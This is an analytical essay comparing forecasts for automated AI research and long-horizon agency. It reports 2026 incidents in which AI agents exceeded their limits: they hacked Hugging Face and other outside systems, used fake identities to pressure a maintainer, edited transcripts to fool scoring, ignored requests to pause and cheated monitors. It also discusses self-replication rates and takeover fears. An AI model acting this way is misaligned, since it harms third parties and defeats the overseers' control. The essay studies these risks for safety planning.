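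An AI would have to complete these four stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it passed each stage 60% of the time, it would pass all of them 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). It could retry a failed purchase, but a single alert at a later stage might end the attempt. The tests are also simpler than the real tasks, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try. Models might also have underperformed on purpose. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs of this and found none, although its monitor could miss a model that never wrote down its intentions.

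Later tests combined several stages of replication. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent had to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none, while the newer GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. The website Live in the Future reports a rise from 6% to 81%. Some copies then broke into another computer and made their own copy, in a chain of three hops. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, did as well as GPT-5.4. Anyone can download Qwen's weights, so a copy of it wouldn't have to steal them first.

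The main objection is that the target computers were easy to break into. As Live in the Future notes, real companies have several layers of protection and guard machines with expensive processors most closely. How much this matters depends on how many attempts each copy can make. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and a copy makes n attempts before somebody disables it, the number of copies grows on average when

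n × p > 1

Each copy needs at least 17 attempts at a success rate of 6%, four at 33%, and two at 81%. If better protection cut the rate from 81% to 8%, each copy would need 13. The Palisade tests measure the success rate, p, on weak targets. The number of attempts a copy can make, n, depends on how long it can stay in place, which was among the abilities models were worst at in RepliBench.

### What the agents did in 2026

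The largest incident began as a test of hacking ability. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to obtain a secret code. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents nevertheless set up a message board on one of OpenAI's internal servers. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

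According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and collected login details for other services. By 19 July they had full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Wijk and colleagues, who work at METR and Redwood Research, investigated without payment from OpenAI. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, but their investigation covered little outside 7 to 13 July.

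Anthropic then searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by Anthropic's testing partner Irregular, in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the exercises connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In the case Anthropic considers most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. The other cases involved Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model.

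Mythos 5 also took most of the unauthorised actions in a separate test at AISI between 25 and 28 July. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

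In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, which were milder. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description.

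### Time and skill

None of these agents worked alone for the weeks or months that long-horizon agency requires. Each of the seven runs in Anthropic's four cases involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, AISI's incident lasted four days, and the police tip consisted of a single web form.

The attack on Hugging Face is the most interesting case, because the project continued after individual agents had stopped. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and many of them passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar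 ability couldn't have managed, however long it ran. This is good evidence for Cotra's earlier suggestion that teams of agents can keep a long project going by handing over notes.

But the group was bad at judging what was worth doing. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce the secret code for any of their tasks. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist, much as the vending agent reported a theft after its own mistake about a delivery. They also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

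A research team with these faults would waste most of its computing budget. The same faults did little to protect Hugging Face, because the agents could do serious damage without a sensible reason. Such harm requires technical skill and persistence over a few days, but much less judgement than good research.

### Assigned tasks and other goals

Anthropic found that Claude was trying to complete the assigned exercise in all four of its cases. It attributed the behavior to recklessness, meaning that the models kept going even when they might cause harm, and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite many signs that it wasn't. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from various points. Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more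 likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but carried on in most of the reruns. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but these experiments convinced it that the models were also at fault.

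Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four cases. This is the company's own assessment, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. In AISI's test, by contrast, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly questioned the malicious code. At OpenAI, at least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts. They found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small trials. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

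Some of OpenAI's agents had moved further from their instructions, abandoning their own tasks to collect access and login details that might be useful to the group. They also picked up goals from one another. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part. An agent that only wants to pass a test has little reason to keep running after the test ends, but a group that recruits new members and passes its goals on to them might have a reason to continue, even if none of its members started with a goal beyond the test.

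Models vary a lot in how often they behave this way. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training may therefore make models less likely to act this way even as their capabilities grow. But the newer models took harmful action only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

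### How people found out

OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a server failure in early July didn't know how significant it was that the team had seen this. They closed some security holes and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The company restarted its tests, and agents had a new message board running by 8 July.

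Anthropic discovered its cases by searching old transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the earliest incident, from January. Staff found that incident in August, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AISI reacted fastest, stopping all the runs within an hour of noticing unusual data leaving a test system, though the unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier.

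These delays are weak evidence that agents are good at hiding, because in most cases nobody was watching closely. OpenAI normally uses other models to monitor its agents' written reasoning, but it hadn't done so in these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Monitors can also repeat an agent's mistake. When Anthropic ran several new monitors on its old transcripts, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

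### Whether dangerous autonomy has already arrived

There is a good case that harmful autonomy has come before full automation of research. METR had judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate multi-week research projects, yet the model broke into a real company's database and tried to deceive strangers. OpenAI's agents compromised two companies while people were still setting OpenAI's research priorities. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

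Sceptics can reply that these were brief episodes in badly set up tests. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that OpenAI's incident was mainly a failure of containment, and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. The testers had switched off many safeguards and told the agents to hack something. Some tasks were impossible, and 93% of the tasks discussed on OpenAI's message board had never been solved by any of its models. OpenAI later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic found that the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

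These facts concern what agents are inclined and permitted to do. They make a repeat in ordinary use less likely, but the agents had the ability either way, and testers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. Misconfiguration also explains only some of the cases. OpenAI had tested its barriers, and the agents got through them by finding flaws nobody knew about. AISI chose to allow internet access, and some of the milder cases at Anthropic happened in internal use.

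The sceptics have a stronger point about duration. The incidents are good evidence that agents can take serious unauthorised action, but not that they can keep operating when people want them to stop. The agents depended on computers that their testers provided. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly because the runs of all the attack's main coordinators had ended by the morning of 12 July, and partly because the attack had revealed little about the scoring program. Agents regained internet access soon after OpenAI's clean-up in early July, but only because OpenAI had launched new tests.

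Dangerous autonomy, at least in the form of brief but serious unauthorised action, therefore appeared before either milestone. At the time, AI was already doing much of the engineering in AI research but couldn't yet run a research programme or a long commercial project alone. The 2026 incidents are much weaker evidence that a self-sustaining AI will arrive early, because such an AI would need many of the skills that competent long-horizon agency requires.

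The incidents also slowed research for a time. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI announced its research intern 11 days later, so the pause didn't prevent partial automation. Southern reports that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. If Reed is right that AI gets good at what it can practise, such restrictions could slow progress on open-ended internet work more than on coding, which agents can practise offline. That could extend automated research's lead over long-horizon agency.

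## Expert forecasts and surveys

Forecasters who give dates for both milestones expect AI to take over AI research before it can do all other jobs, usually by a few years at most. Comparing separate forecasts produces an apparent gap of more than 20 years, most of which comes from asking different people different questions.

### When AI might run its own research

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term roughly describes AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI, which is close to Cotra's parity. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz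 (2026) puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing like it appeared by the end of 2028.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimates at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, argues that AI research needs few radical ideas and consists mostly of scaling up a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Much of Clark's evidence comes from scored tests. In one, where models have to make a training program run faster, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. These tests measure little of research judgement, but Clark accepts that uncreative AI would make slower progress. The system in this forecast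 might therefore be closer to adequacy than to parity.

Others expect a longer wait. In 2026, Redwood Research raised its estimate of the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI R&D. Its assumptions are deliberately conservative, and it dates from February, nine months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

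| Forecaster | What AI has to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Be worth more to a company than the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Same | A little under 50% in 2027 |
| Clark | Plausibly build its own successor alone | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Redwood Research | Fully automate AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| METR | Automate over 99% of AI research | Median of late 2032 |

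OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher doesn't belong in the table because it is a company's goal, not a forecast.

### How a model produces a date

The AI Futures Project has a simple method for dating an earlier milestone, full automation of coding. It starts with coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the method tracks the amount above 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is U₀ now and coding is fully automated when it reaches U₁, the wait is

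D × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where D is the doubling time in months. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, estimated that uplift was 2, that it would have to reach 20, and that D was five months. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one of these estimates at a time.

| Estimates | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
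|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Coding fully automated at an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |

The forecast date depends most on present uplift, which is hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x in an April survey, while the raw results of METR's trial with programmers were no higher than 1.2x.

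An AI that can do all the coding still needs research judgement before it can replace researchers. The group's full model simulates how this judgement improves and how each improvement in AI speeds up the next. *TasteVal* reports that the model is highly sensitive to how fast judgement improves. Using *TasteVal*'s measurements moved the model's median date for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) from mid-2030 to late 2028. The earlier date assumes that judgement improves as fast in real AI research as on *TasteVal*'s tasks.

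In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times its historical rate. In the runs of their model that matched this figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in research judgement with no further speed-up from automation, and mid-2028 by extending the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report.

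The February date deserves the least trust. Before METR's assessment, even the group's most aggressive settings gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so the date relies on runs that were rare in the model. An estimate this unlikely under the model may mean that the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused, which outsiders can't check.

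### When AI might do everyone else's work

The best-known forecast of broad competence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey taken in April and May. It asked when most of its panel would agree that a commercially available AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert answered 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, answered 2047.

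Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Under the same assumption, the experts' date for a 75% chance was 2065. If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

The 23-year gap between Lifland and colleagues' 2027 for automated research and the expert panel's 2050 for broad competence comes from combining two separate forecasts, and neither group predicted such a gap. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That standard is about as demanding as the panel's, yet the panel's median is more than 20 years later. The groups therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress, and hardly at all about which milestone comes first. The panel also answered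 six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and its question requires a product on sale at a reasonable price, which could take years after a laboratory has the capability.

Both standards are higher than competent long-horizon agency. An agent could run an online shop well for six months and still be a poor lawyer or translator. Because an AI that could do all white-collar work could also run long projects, these dates are better read as the latest each forecaster would expect such agency to arrive.

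Projecting METR's time horizons gives earlier dates, but they differ by about two years depending on the starting horizon and doubling time. If the best 50% horizon was five hours in early 2026 and doubled every seven months, it would reach 167 hours, a working month, around January 2029. If it started from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and doubled every 89 days, as on METR's revised tasks, it would reach 167 hours in about January 2027. Both projections concern software. If open-ended work trails software by as much as computer use did in 2025, it would reach the same level at least 20 months later.

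### Forecasts of both milestones

The gap between two forecast dates is more informative when the same person gives both dates. Lifland and colleagues gave a median of mid-2027 for the superhuman researcher and a 50% chance of full white-collar automation by the end of that year. Those medians are six months apart, so the gap these forecasters expect must be short. They expect the first system to build the second. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland's median estimate for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about one. The superhuman researcher and full white-collar automation both fall within that interval.

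Cotra predicts the same order on a slower schedule. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, around 2031. The next stage is AI production, which includes mining, power plants and chip factories. Cotra thinks AI systems will reach it fairly directly, because those that emerge from automated research will learn new skills from far less data than present systems need. Reed disputes this assumption. If learning a new field always takes a lot of practice in that field, Cotra's dates for research could be right and the later dates much too early.

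Two forecasts about automating AI research are conditional on AI doing long tasks in research and software. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) rated full automation of AI research by the start of 2028 as unlikely, even if AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by then. In forecasts included in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), superforecasters put the chance that automation will dramatically speed up AI progress at 8%, rising to 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

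These forecasts are all consistent with AI first managing month-long projects in software and research, then running AI research without people, and later doing all other office work. Competence at ordinary long projects, such as running the shop, could come at almost any point after the first step, and no forecaster here gives it a separate date.

Some forecasters also put dangerous autonomy close to automated research. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistically possible that people will lose control over the future during 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman researcher.

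### What happens to the pace afterwards

The gap after automated research depends heavily on whether AI progress keeps accelerating once people are out of the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw from METR's assessment of Anthropic. One is that full automation will come sooner, and Davidson thinks the assessment strongly supports it. The other is that progress will then speed up until AI is superintelligent, for which Davidson sees only moderate support. That would require a feedback loop to keep strengthening itself even with a fixed supply of computers. Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

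1. **Better AI provides more research labour.** This stage looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in capability recently produced a large rise in the amount of useful research work.
2. **More labour produces more research overall.** Progress has roughly doubled without stalling for lack of computers, which counts against the view that computing power already sets a hard limit. The limit could still appear later, particularly if the best new methods work only in larger training runs.
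3. **More research produces better AI.** This stage looks slightly stronger. Some recent progress came from finds that were unusually productive, such as reinforcement learning, and not from extra effort.

Davidson notes that people who doubt the first stage should raise their estimate of the third, since something must have caused the faster progress. The evidence is weakest for the second stage, because Davidson assumes that only labour sped up. If Tadepalli is right about Anthropic's extra computers for experiments, the company hasn't yet tested what happens when only labour grows.

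Economists summarise the strength of such a loop with a number, r: how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort so far doubles. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* counts only labour as effort and leaves the stock of computers unchanged, which makes r lower than in studies that count every input. If the supply of AI labour grows in proportion to the software's efficiency, each doubling takes

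2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the pace is steady. At r = 1.5 each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last, so if the first takes four months, five take 13 months. At r = 0.7 each takes 35% longer than the last, and the same five take well over three years.

Davidson is unsure whether progress would keep accelerating once AI research is automated, but expects automation to make it two to three times faster even if it doesn't. Work on long-horizon agency that would otherwise take three years would then take 12 to 18 months, provided it depends on research rather than years of practice in real shops and offices.

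### How earlier forecasts have done

Cotra forecast on 14 January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Planned Obsolescence (2026) raised the forecast to more than 100. METR can't reliably measure horizons this long, but at its 89-day doubling time, a 12-hour horizon in early February would grow to about 150 hours by the end of December, so the January forecast was almost certainly too low. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026. People were still choosing the direction of research in early December, but that doesn't count against a 10% forecast.

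*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd also underestimated progress, mostly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last.

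| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| First famous unsolved mathematics problem solved by AI | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | Forecasting Research Institute's experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Time horizon on easily checked software tasks, compared with METR's tasks | Redwood Research: 4 times as long | About 20 times as long |
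| Score on SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

The last row shows an error in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and later raised the estimate to 75%. Their own forecasts have moved back and forth. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI as 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Because these forecasts can move by more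 than a year within a few months, they can't establish a six-month gap between milestones.

Nearly all the large underestimates concern tasks that a program or a proof can check. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. That effect depends partly on how quickly businesses adopt new tools, so its absence is only weak evidence about what AI can do. Still, this forecasting record gives less reason to move the 2050 and 2047 dates earlier than it does for the automated research dates.

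## What each order would mean for human control and safety work

If AI automates research before it can act dangerously on its own, people will have time to use it for safety work while they still control it. Some of that time has already passed, since agents carried out brief but serious unauthorised attacks in 2026. The rest may last until AI systems can keep operating for months against people's wishes.

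### Research first: a window that shrinks

Nobody has measured how far away such systems are. As an example, take the 20-month lag between coding and computer use in 2025, and suppose that dangerous autonomy would arrive 20 months from now at the old pace of research. Automated research brings that date closer. If L is the lag at the old pace and research runs s times as fast, then

window = L / s

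At double the old pace, 20 months becomes ten. If the speed-up also compounds, so that the pace starts at s and doubles every d months, then

window = d × log₂(1 + (L × ln 2) / (s × d))

| Pace of research | Window |
|---|---|
| Old pace | 20 months |
| Twice the old pace, steady | 10 months |
| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles every 12 months | 7.9 months |
| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles every 6 months | 6.6 months |
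| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles every 3 months | 5.2 months |

The initial doubling of the pace accounts for most of the lost time. Even very fast compounding after that removes less than half of the remaining ten months, because the window ends before the pace has had much time to grow.

The calculation fails if long-horizon agency depends on something that faster research can't speed up. Suppose half of the 20 months is practice in real shops and offices, and this can start only when the research is finished. Doubling the pace of research then leaves 15 months, and even a tenfold speed-up leaves 11. If Reed's argument about practice is right, it would be good news for control. But it offers less protection against hacking than against the other skills an AI would need to support itself for months, because agents can practise hacking on a company's own computers.

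A shorter window also matters less if safety research speeds up too. If safety research runs at a times its old pace, the window contains

a × L / s

months' worth of safety research at the old pace. If both kinds of research double in speed, researchers can still do 20 months' worth of safety work in ten months. If safety research runs only 1.2 times as fast, they can do 12 months' worth. Lawmakers get no such compensation, because passing a law takes as long as it did before. Toner and colleagues add that people would probably oversee research less closely as AI did more of it, and that the most advanced systems inside companies could get further ahead of those the public can see.

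### What automated safety researchers have done

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI could use the window well. The researchers built a team of research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

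For each fault, some agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum.

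The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the three to five tests for each fault by taking their geometric mean. A method that scored 0.5 on two tests and zero on a third would score zero overall, so agents couldn't succeed by fixing one narrow version of the fault.

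The agents' methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents found a better method for all seven faults that the researchers addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours.

That comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores. It is still useful for planning, because the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference, which suggests they need little direction once somebody has chosen the tests.

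A later experiment is closer to what a company would need in the window. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. The real gap is probably larger, because Sonnet 5 had used that audit to choose its data. Even so, Sonnet 5's data made the more capable model behave considerably better on these measures.

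Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

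The speed of experiments is a more basic limit. In ten months, one processor could run about 14,400 half-hour experiments in sequence. If a fault appears only after an agent has worked for three days, the same processor could run only 100. A company can buy more processors and run a hundred experiments at once, but then it can't use the results of each to design the next. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, even if it doesn't stall.

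### Why safety research may speed up later

Jan Wehner argues in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* that AI will make most capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. If safety research sped up two years after capabilities research, capabilities research would make 20 years' worth of progress in those two years, while safety research would make little more than two.

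Wehner rated five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make work easier to speed up with AI. The weighted average was 6.45 for capabilities and 5.21 for safety. Capabilities research had its largest advantage in clear feedback, where it averaged 7.5 against 3.4 for safety. But safety research depends less on computing power, so it should gain more from extra AI labour, which nearly offsets its disadvantage in feedback. Most of the remaining gap arises because capabilities research is more routine, companies have more reason to automate it, and misaligned AI might sabotage safety work in particular.

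The ratings are rough guesses by one person and several chatbots, and Wehner spent about a week on the project. Even so, the weight on computing power would have to more than double for safety to come out ahead. Scores for individual research areas also vary a lot. Testing models for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, higher than improving pretraining methods at 5.37, while alignment theory came last at 4.04. Some safety work could therefore speed up early, with the most theoretical work speeding up later.

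One reader replied that capabilities research will get harder to speed up as AI improves. When agents can do week-long tasks, a developer may need weeks to find out whether a new model is better, but many safety experiments will still take minutes or hours. Wehner rated the two fields almost equally on task length, so a large difference in task length would narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt the reader's argument, since the worst alignment failures may also show up only in long tasks.

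*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, raises a problem that faster experiments wouldn't solve. The final step of safety research is to decide from all the evidence whether the next model is safe to use. Developers can't test this by putting a model in a position to cause a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much those tests reveal. If they judge wrongly, there may be no clear sign of the mistake until a catastrophe happens, whereas in most sciences later work would expose it.

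Research agents have so far lacked this kind of judgement, and an agent could get it wrong without intending to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. A human reviewer might not look for such an odd mistake. Training an agent on reviewers' approval makes this worse, because it removes only the mistakes they notice.

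Combining the evidence is also difficult. If each of five independent tests has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance that the model passes all five is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But if half of that 20% comes from a single blind spot that all the tests share, the chance is about one in ten. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand reassuring papers from them might provide little more evidence than one.

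Chen and colleagues don't answer this objection in their experiments, and they say their results may not extend to work that is hard to check. If automated research arrives first, AI could help reduce faults that people know how to measure before competent long-horizon agents arrive. It would be much less reliable at discovering unknown faults or deciding when a model is safe.

### Agency first: more warnings and more harm

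In the agency-first order, companies and individuals deploy large numbers of agents that can work alone for months, while people still do most of the research, so harm comes from many places at once. Suppose a million agents each complete one job a month, and one job in 10,000 ends in a serious unauthorised action, which makes 100 cases a month. If developers learn enough from these cases to halve the rate every month, the total number of cases never reaches 200. But if the number of agents also doubles every month, the number of new cases stays at 100 a month.

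If long-horizon agency arrived first, people would have more time to respond, because a 20-month lag stays at 20 months when AI isn't speeding up research. Researchers would also have capable agents to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

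Warnings have already changed what companies do. Amodei names the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for wanting to slow AI progress, and OpenAI paused some of its training. But little happened after an OpenAI team first saw an agent using a message board in May, so a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act.

The first large incident might also be too big to serve as a warning. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of infected computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's fear, and agents have not yet shown such persistence. If they did, recovering from the first attack might take longer than preparing for the next.

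The extra time may also be shorter than it looks, because a company whose agents could work alone for months would immediately try to use them as researchers. If those agents lacked only research judgement, and it improved quickly, the agency-first order would differ little from the simultaneous one.

### Both together: almost no time to prepare

If the two milestones are close together, faster research shortens the gap between them. A gap of three months at the old pace would be six weeks if research ran twice as fast. Six weeks is barely enough time for one careful study of a new model, and too little for a programme of safety research.

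Using AI for safety work also becomes circular if capable research and dangerous autonomy arrive in the same model, because people have to decide whether to trust the model before they can use its research. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps establish that the next one is safe. The plan starts with an agent that people have good reason to trust, and works best when each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. An earlier, weaker model could still help test a new one, as Sonnet 5 did with Opus 4.8, but the more sudden the jump in capability, the less those tests would reveal.

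People would therefore have to rely on whatever they had put in place beforehand, such as tests that already work, secure computers, and an agreement about when to stop.

### Which safety work gains value

Much safety work is useful in every order, but its relative value changes.

| Work | Research first | Agency first | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning alignment problems into tests that agents can improve on | High: it gives automated researchers something to do | Moderate: people can use the tests, more slowly | High, if the tests exist beforehand |
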